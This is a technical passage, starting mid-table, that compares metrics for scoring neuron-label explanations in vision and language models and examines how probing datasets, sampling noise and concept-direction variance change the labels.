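| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
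| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | borderline |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fails extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fails extra labels |
| Concept AUC | 95% | 59% | fails extra labels |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | fails extra labels |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fails missing labels |
| Activation AUC | 53% | 100% | fails missing labels |
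| MAD | 60% | 99% | fails missing labels |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | fails missing labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | fails both |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | fails both |

A metric whose score rose or fell by chance would get a rate near 50%. Precision, for example, stays the same on average when labels disappear at random, so it falls for roughly half of the neurons. Recall does worse than chance on the test with extra labels because adding labels can never lower it.

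Inverse AUPRC is borderline because it fails for simulated neurons whose concept appears in half the images. WPMI's result depends on its weight λ. If λ is too small, the term that penalises common words has little effect, and WPMI ignores most images, as recall does. WPMI's pass rate on extra labels was 0% in three settings and between 79% and 100% in the others. CLIP-Dissect's labels therefore depend on how well λ is chosen.

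The averages also hide a split. These are the pass rates on missing labels in each setting:

| Neurons | Activation AUC | MAD | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet transformer, output | 21% | 49% | 95% | 100% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, hidden | 47% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Places365 ResNet-18, output | 42% | 47% | 57% | 99% |
| Places365 ResNet-18, hidden | 50% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Bird attributes, bottleneck model | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
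| Bird attributes, classifiers on CLIP | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small (language model), output | 34% | 50% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 XL (language model), output | 29% | 49% | 98% | 99% |

Activation AUC and MAD do well on birds but no better than chance elsewhere. Each bird attribute is present in at least 5% of the photographs, while an ImageNet class covers 0.1%. Rarity has the same effect here as in the lighthouse example, so both metrics can be adequate for common concepts.

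Oikarinen and colleagues state on their project page that passing requires 90% in each setting. In the third row, IoU and F1 reach only 57%, and AUPRC reaches 84%. Only correlation and cosine similarity are above 90% in every setting of both tests.

The cut-off may explain IoU's low rate. Suppose the cut-off is so strict that only 4 images count as high, all among the 100 images with the concept. IoU is then 4/100, or 0.04. If half of the labels disappear and 3 of the 4 images happen to keep theirs, IoU rises to 3/51, or 0.06. Correlation needs no cut-off, which is a practical reason to use it.

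IoU's 100% score in the two hidden-layer settings is weaker evidence for IoU than it appears. Hidden neurons have no known concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the class or group of classes with the highest IoU as the correct one. Because that concept was chosen for its high IoU, removing labels from it is likely to lower IoU. Correlation also reached 100% in these settings without that advantage.

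When real labels are too narrow or too broad, the errors aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with related concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They replaced a concept with its largest subclass or its smallest superclass. With the subclass, the pass rate was 100% for correlation, 92% for IoU, 54% for activation AUC and 52% for MAD. With the superclass, recall's pass rate stayed at 0%, while those of correlation and IoU were above 99%. The random changes are therefore a reasonable substitute for real mistakes, at least for ImageNet classes.

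A metric's weakness can also affect the labels that a method chooses. INVERT maximises activation AUC, and combining concepts gives it more ways to do so. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) graded INVERT's single-concept and combined labels by correlation with SigLIP's estimates. The combined labels scored higher on a ResNet-50 (0.234 against 0.187) but lower on a vision transformer (0.110 against 0.134), where the gap is several times its standard error. Searching for a higher AUC can therefore produce labels that fit the full range of activations less well.

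### Top-and-random sampling

Calculating a correlation over a whole dataset takes a lot of compute, so when researchers at OpenAI labelled neurons in a language model in 2023, they evaluated each label on a sample that mixed the neuron's top inputs with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this *top-and-random sampling* with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random inputs, and correlation's pass rate on extra labels dropped from 100% to 60%.

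The lighthouse neuron shows why. Suppose 25 images in the sample activate it and 25 are drawn at random from the other 99,900. Only 100 of those 99,900 have a false label, so the chance that the sample contains any of them is about 2.5%. Otherwise, the correlation is still exactly 1. In a simulation with an equally rare concept, the score fell in 2.7% of cases. Correlation behaves like recall here because the sample concentrates on top inputs.

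Weighting the images, as in the crowd study's importance sampling, removes this bias. But most samples in the lighthouse example would still contain no false label, so a single corrected score would be unreliable. In the crowd study, corrected sampling based on activations alone was much better than purely random sampling, but worse than sampling that also used SigLIP's estimates.

The order of passages in such a sample can also reveal which ones have high activation. OpenAI's files list each neuron's top passages first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried a rule that predicts high activation for the first five passages without using the explanation. On 400 neurons, it reached an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions based on the explanations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so its score may be somewhat inflated.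 Even so, a high correlation on a top-and-random sample should be compared with a baseline of this kind before it is treated as evidence for an explanation.

### Ranking labels for neurons with a known concept

The label tests show whether spoiling a label changes a metric's score. A second test measures whether a metric gives correct labels higher scores than wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues score every pair of neuron and candidate label, sort the pairs by score and compute the AUPRC of the sorted list, which they call *meta-AUPRC*. It is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong pair, and close to 0 for random scores.

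For example, two neurons and three labels give six pairs, two of them correct. If the correct pairs rank first and third, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second. Each adds half of the recall, so the meta-AUPRC is (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. Because the list includes pairs from all neurons, a metric's scores also have to be comparable across neurons.

The difficulty of this test depends on the candidate labels. The next table shows the results for a vision transformer, first with only the 1,000 ImageNet classes and then with 400 broader classes added, each with its own output neuron:

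| Metric | Classes only | With broader classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Activation AUC | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| MAD | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

When the candidate labels are only the ImageNet classes, 15 of the 18 metrics score above 0.99, so the test can hardly distinguish them. These classes rarely contain one another, so the list has few labels that are too broad or too narrow for a neuron. When broader and narrower labels are included, recall can give "dog" a near-perfect score for a neuron that detects one breed, and recall's meta-AUPRC drops sharply. MAD instead favors labels that are too narrow, as in the beagle example. A benchmark that uses only class names as candidates would miss both failures.

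Averaged over all settings, the results are:

| Metric | Meta-AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| Activation AUC | 0.76 |
| MAD | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 |

(The caption of the original table gives eight settings, but the averages match the ten in the paper's appendix. The label tests used eight.)

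Oikarinen and colleagues note that the metrics that passed the label tests generally do better here too. The advantage is clear for correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, but F1 and IoU are only 0.005 ahead of inverse balanced accuracy and 0.01 ahead of precision, both of which failed the label tests. This is probably because F1 and IoU reduce activations to a yes or no, which discards information and requires a single cut-off to suit every neuron.

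Correlation doesn't always rank first: AUPRC ranked first in all three settings where SigLIP estimated which images show a class, for example by 0.75 to 0.70 on the transformer with broader classes. AUPRC uses only the order of the concept values, so it may be less affected when a model's estimates have the right order but the wrong magnitude. This matters for comparisons of hidden neurons, where such estimates are often the only practical labels.

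Spearman correlation does so badly because it gives as much weight to the order of the weakest activations as to the order of the strongest. Suppose the lighthouse neuron has tiny, random activations on the other 99,900 images. The correct label then has a Spearman correlation of only 0.05. If outdoor photographs make up half of the collection and rank on average 4,000 places higher than indoor ones, "outdoors" scores 0.07, which is higher than the correct label.

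### F1 and IoU

F1 and IoU share a row in the tables because they always put the same labels in the same order. One follows from the other:

F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

This function rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the label with the higher IoU also has the higher F1. A method therefore chooses the same label for a neuron whichever of the two scores it uses.

The choice between IoU and F1 can change which method has the higher average score across neurons. Suppose method A's labels for two neurons both have an IoU of 0.5, while method B's have IoUs of 1 and 0.05. B has the higher mean IoU, 0.525 to 0.5. But A's F1 scores are both 0.67, while B's are 1 and 0.10, so A has the higher mean F1, 0.67 to 0.55. The order changes because F1 gives relatively more credit for moderate overlap. Authors who report only one of the two averages should therefore also report the scores of individual neurons,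 so that readers can calculate the other.

A practical advantage of F1 is that its two parts, recall and precision, can be measured with different sources. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using raters for recall and generated pictures of the concept for precision. Both measurements are relatively cheap, and together they penalize labels that are too broad or too narrow.

The same idea can improve other metrics. Concept AUC and activation AUC each fail one of the label tests on simulated neurons, but their harmonic mean passes the tests. On the transformer with broader classes, the harmonic mean has a meta-AUPRC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 for the two AUCs alone and 0.94 for correlation.

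### Cosine similarity and the average activation

Correlation is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting each vector's average. The two metrics score almost the same in most settings because output neurons are close to zero on most images, so there is little to subtract.

For other neurons, the average activation can determine which label scores highest. Suppose we add 1 to every activation of the lighthouse neuron, so that its activation is 2 on lighthouses and 1 on everything else. The cosine similarity of the correct label drops from 1 to 0.06, while that of a vague label that applies to 90,000 of the images, including all the lighthouses, rises from 0.03 to 0.95. Correlation doesn't change for either label.

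Oikarinen and colleagues made the same change to the neurons of a bird model. In the paper's table, the meta-AUPRC of cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other metric stayed the same. (The paper's text gives different figures, but they show the same large drop.) The change is harmless to the network, since the next layer can cancel a constant. They therefore recommend correlation over cosine similarity.

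This also explains why "photo" scored higher than "sea lion" under cosine similarity in the CLIP-Dissect example. With correlation, the same five images give "sea lion" a score of 0.56 and "photo" −0.25. Running CLIP-Dissect with correlation would be worthwhile, since the original comparison of four rules didn't include it.

### Errors the label tests can't detect

Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both in every setting but still fails when the average activation changes.

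The tests also use only yes-or-no concept labels, so they can't show whether a metric penalizes an explanation for getting the strength of the response wrong. Suppose a neuron's activations on three images are 2, 1 and 0. One explanation predicts exactly these values and another predicts 1, 2 and 0. If any value above 0 counts as active, both explanations have an IoU of 1, but their correlations with the neuron's activations are 1 and 0.5. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of error, using 80 artificial features and pairs of explanations that mark the same inputs as active but reverse the order of their strengths.

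A sound formula can also give unstable results if the sample is too small or varies too much. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined simulation scoring for language models, in which a model predicts a feature's activations from its explanation. When the researchers scored the same features again on newly drawn examples, the rankings agreed less than they would by chance. The label tests don't measure this instability because they change the labels but keep the same images.

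The second test has a narrower basis than the first because it needs neurons whose correct label is known. It uses output neurons and neurons trained to detect named attributes. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may differ systematically from these, but they are more confident about the label tests, whose results follow from the arithmetic of rare concepts and don't depend on the network.

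Both tests cover only which inputs activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the classifier's output. Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework. Testing descriptions of a neuron's effects would require something closer to the deletion tests for clustered concepts.

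## How the choice of images changes the label

A neuron's label can also change when the images change but the rule stays the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). At the time, most methods relied on the few datasets with human concept labels.

### One classifier, two sets of photographs

They explained one network, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 scenes, using two probing datasets, both subsets of Broden. One had 19,733 images from ADE20K and the other had 10,103 from Pascal, which also has labelled objects and parts.

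With Network Dissection, 123 neurons received a label from each dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged 60 of these pairs to be very different (the paper's appendix gives 69). Some examples, with the IoU of each label:

| Neuron | Label with ADE20K | Label with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
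| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) |

Explanations of whole classes changed too. A linear model predicted the classifier's answer from the human concept labels, and the concepts with the largest weights served as the explanation. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

They also computed TCAV's concept directions for 32 concepts, once with images from ADE20K and once with images from Pascal. Each direction detected its concept well in the dataset it came from, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

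This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two directions can differ greatly while images produce almost the same activations along both. Suppose a layer has two neurons that vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with 0.1. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but their concept activations have a correlation of 0.995, because nearly all the variation comes from the first neuron. A more direct test would use each direction to detect the concept in the other dataset.

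### Both labels can be right

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

A difference in frequency is enough to change a label. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of pictures with pool tables, 90% of pictures with horses and nothing else, and no picture shows both:

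| | Pool tables in 1% of pictures, horses in 0.1% | Pool tables in 0.1%, horses in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| IoU with "pool table" | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| IoU with "horse" | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Precision of either label | 0.90 | 0.90 |

More pictures from the same source wouldn't change these scores. Each label is the best single word for its own dataset, and a full description needs both labels. Precision doesn't change because it uses only the pictures that show the concept, however many there are.

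Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether their neurons respond to several things. They ruled this out for most of the neurons because only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 with both labels, but this isn't conclusive. In the example, if horses were 100 times rarer than pool tables, the neuron's IoU with "horse" would be about 0.01, even though it responds to horses as reliably as it does to pool tables.

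ADE20K also has the labels "plane" and "autobus" where Pascal has "airplane" and "bus", so changing the pictures changed the concept set too. CLIP-Dissect avoids this problem, but its labels for output neurons were still closer to the class names with ImageNet's pictures than with Broden's. When Oikarinen and Weng used both collections, the similarity was almost the same as with ImageNet alone, probably because SoftWPMI uses only each neuron's top hundred images, and these could still come from ImageNet.

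Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on the probing pictures to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of pictures with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how often any explanation based on the same pictures can reproduce the predictions, because a list of labelled concepts contains less information than the network's own features. Pascal's figure may be lower partly because the dataset is smaller.

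Labels can be irrelevant when the images used to choose them look little like the ones the classifier was trained on. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled a bird classifier's neurons using scenes from ADE20K, and the best matches in the highest activation range included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. Both scores are far above Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04, but neither label helps explain how the network distinguishes birds. In a study with 100 participants, the ADE20K labels averaged 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.30 for labels based on bird photographs and a segmentation model's outlines. The second set also drew on a vocabulary chosen for birds, so the images weren't the only cause of the gap.

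### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If toilets and bathtubs explain why a network recognises a bathroom, the network must be able to recognise toilets and bathtubs. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored the classifiers by *normalised average precision*, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a concept above pictures without it, calculated as if all concepts and classes were equally rare.

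| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts with the highest weights in its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

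That requirement is probably too strict, because a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer. If it detects each of five concepts correctly 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. The network then predicts the class more accurately than it detects any of the concepts, even though it uses only those concepts to make the prediction. The comparison also favours the classes, since the scene classifier was trained on them, while some concepts had only a little over ten positive examples. A very low score is still a good reason for doubt. If the features contain hardly any information about screen doors, "screen door" may have a high weight only because screen doors often appear in pictures of bathrooms.

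### Noise in concept directions

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, responded to these findings with a method called U-ACE. They argue that explanations differ between datasets partly because concept frequencies differ and partly because the estimates are noisy. U-ACE gives less importance to concepts whose activations are uncertain. In a simplified setting, the importance of concept k is approximately

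v_k = (u_k · w) / (u_k · u_k + λσ_k²)

The vector w determines the class score, u_k is the concept's average direction, σ_k² is the uncertainty of that direction, and λ sets the strength of the correction. As the uncertainty grows, the importance approaches zero.

They used the same two datasets and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each class, they ranked the concepts by importance and divided each rank by the number of concepts. When they switched datasets, the ranks of important concepts moved by an average of 0.41 with TCAV and 0.19 with U-ACE. For comparison, a concept that ranked first with one dataset and had a random rank with the other would move by 0.5 on average. The ranks also moved by 0.41 with a regression on human concept labels, and a model's mistakes in detecting concepts can't explain that.

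A stable ranking can still be wrong, so Piratla and colleagues also compared each method with the human-label regression on the same dataset. U-ACE came closest to the regression. But the regression's ranking changes with the dataset, so this test can't show which dataset gives the better explanation.

TCAV's directions vary even with a single dataset, because each run compares the concept's pictures with a random sample of others. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that under certain conditions the variance of a direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The TCAV score may still vary as N grows, because it counts only the signs of the slopes.

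Suppose a concept has no effect on a class, so its true slope in the last hidden layer is zero. Each run's direction will be slightly off, which makes the measured slope slightly positive or negative. All images have the same slope in that layer, so the score will be 1 in about half of the runs and 0 in the others. A larger sample brings the slope closer to zero but doesn't make its sign any less random. Averaging the scores over s runs helps, because the variance falls in proportion to 1/s and the average approaches 0.5, the neutral value. *α-TCAV* (2026) also warns that stable directions don't guarantee stable scores.

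### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues analysed how sampling noise affects the labels of single neurons. They point out that labelling resembles machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches a human concept, while labelling searches for a human concept that matches a neuron. In both cases, the best match on a sample of images may do worse on new ones, so results from learning theory also apply to labelling.

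Let ŝ(c) be a concept's score on the probing dataset and s(c) its true score on the whole population of images. If the dataset is a random sample from that population, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ŝ(c) − s(c)| ≤ r, for every concept c in the list at once.

The true score of the chosen label is then at most 2r below that of the best concept, because the sample can overrate the first by r and underrate the second by r. For five common rules, the bound has the form

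r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2m))

where |C| is the number of concepts and m is the effective number of images, which depends on the rule.

Take 50,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, so that ln(2 · 1,000/0.05) is 10.6. Activation is high on 5% of the images, and the concept appears in 0.1% of them, or 50 images. The last two columns give the true scores of two such concepts. One fits the neuron, with high activation on 90% of its images, and the other is unrelated to it. (Yan and colleagues use the names recall and precision the other way round.)

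| Rule | Effective images, m | Error bound, r | Concept that fits | Unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.010 | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| Activation AUC | 50 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 50 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Recall | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| IoU | 2,505 | 0.046 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

AUC and precision have large bounds because they depend on the 50 images that show the concept. Reducing the bound for AUC to 0.01 would take about 53 million images. The number of concepts matters much less because it appears only inside the logarithm. Increasing it from 1,000 to 20,000 raises every bound by about 13%.

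Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. For a concept in 0.1% of images, AUC and precision had much larger errors than recall and IoU. For a concept in 5% of images, AUC had smaller errors than precision, recall and IoU. Accuracy had the smallest errors in both cases.

The bounds describe the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. If the true AUC is 0.95, the standard error with 50 concept images is at most about 0.03. The standard error of the fitting concept's recall is about 0.003, so its lead of 0.017 would be easy to detect. AUC also did much better on real output neurons than in tests with artificial data. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because these neurons separate their own class from the others so well.

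### Why accuracy's small error doesn't help

Images with neither the concept nor high activation dominate the accuracy score, which is why accuracy has a small error and also why it failed the label tests. The fitting concept therefore scores only 0.002 higher than the unrelated one, much less than the error bound. With AUC, the gap is 0.43, larger than the bound of 0.33.

Accuracy can also rank concepts in the wrong order even without sampling error. The dog neuron from before has high activation on 2,500 of 50,000 images, all of them among the 5,900 that show dogs. The label "dog" is wrong on the other 3,400 dog images, so its accuracy is 0.932. A word that applies to none of the images is wrong only on the 2,500 with high activation, so its accuracy is 0.950. The useless word therefore ranks above "dog", and a larger sample would not change that. IoU is 0.42 for "dog" and 0 for the useless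 word.

### A set of labels instead of one

Sampling noise can change which concept ranks first, so Yan and colleagues suggest reporting several. Their procedure works with any labelling method:

1. Draw 100 new datasets from the probing images, each as large as the original. Draw with replacement, so that some images appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Label the neuron with each dataset.
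3. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to the set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "dog" wins 70 runs, "puppy" 20, "pet" 6 and "fur" 4, the set is "dog", "puppy" and "pet". This procedure, called a *bootstrap*, adds little computation because the network has to process each image only once. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added about 30% to the computing time.

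Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains c\*, the concept with the highest true score. If each run misses c\* with probability p, and the set accounts for k of the K runs, then

P(c\* is in the set) ≥ Σ K!/(i!(K − i)!) · pⁱ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to K − k − 1.

With K = 100 and k = 95, this is the chance that at most four runs miss c\*. It equals 95% if p is 0.02. Oddly, the guarantee weakens as the set accounts for more runs, and it disappears if the set accounts for all of them. By the reasoning in the proof, c\* can be missing from the set only if it wins at most K − k runs, so the sum could go up to k − 1, which would give a much stronger guarantee.

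Whichever limit is used, the guarantee rests on assumptions that may not hold for hidden neurons. The concept list must contain c\*, and c\* must beat every other concept by a clear margin Δ. For the five rules in the table, the link between the margin and the error rate is

p = 2|C| · exp(−mΔ²/2)

For IoU with 2,500 effective images and 1,000 concepts, a p of 0.02 requires a margin of about 0.10. Few hidden neurons are likely to have a margin that large, since the best single concepts in Network Dissection have an average IoU of about 0.05. Near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy" can also leave almost no margin.

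The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all use the same original images. If a concept appears in 0.1% of the images in a population, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. The 100 new datasets would then contain none either, and repeating the search couldn't make up for the missing examples.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three networks. The table shows how often the most frequent label won, and how many labels it took to account for 90% of the runs:

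| Network | Top label's share, Network Dissection | Top label's share, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was more stable on the first two networks. Yan and colleagues suggest that knowing where in the image a neuron responds makes its labels more stable. This advantage didn't extend to ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, where Network Dissection was much less stable.

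### Noise, population or rule

When two studies label the same neuron differently, the cause may be sampling noise, a different population of images or a different scoring rule. Using more images from the same population reduces only the sampling noise.

One could measure how often labels change by chance by splitting each dataset in half at random and comparing the labels from the two halves. Any additional differences between datasets would come from their content. Ramaswamy and colleagues report no such baseline for their 123 neurons, but the bootstrap gives a rough idea of its size. If a neuron's most common label is chosen in 79% of runs on average, as with Network Dissection on the ResNet-50, two runs will disagree for at most about 37% of neurons. Chance could therefore explain some of the 60 changed labels, though the networks and datasets differ and many of those changes were drastic.

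The rule can change a label even when the images stay the same, as it did for the pet neuron in the first section. The rule also determines how much the population matters. In the pool table example, precision gave the same score in both populations, while IoU reversed the order. But precision also had one of the largest error bounds for rare concepts, so choosing it to reduce the effect of the population makes the scores for those concepts less certain.

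The concept labels must also come from the same source. When La Rosa and Gilpin kept the pictures and concept names but replaced the human-drawn outlines with a segmentation model's, only 56% of the labels in the highest activation range stayed the same. Some mismatches were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player", while others came from the model's mistakes. For example, it often mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines.

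A bootstrap can't detect errors in the outlines or a poor choice of population, because every resampled dataset has the same problems. For example, about 0.5% of the pictures in each resample of ADE20K will show dogs.
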